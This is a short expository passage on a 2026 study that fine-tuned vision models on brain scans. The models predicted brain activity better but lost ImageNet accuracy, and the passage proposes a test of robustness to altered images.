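Fine-tuning on brain data can begin sooner. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) tested it by training vision models further on brain scans of people looking at images. The models became better at predicting brain activity, and scans from more people improved the match further. Shuffling the scans, so that they no longer belonged to the right images, reduced the match, which shows that the models learned something from the brain data and didn't just benefit from extra training.

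However, the models consistently became worse at classifying photographs from ImageNet, a standard test set. A safety benefit might justify some loss of accuracy, but neither measurement tests for one. A direct test would check whether models trained on correctly matched scans misclassify altered images less often than models trained on shuffled scans.
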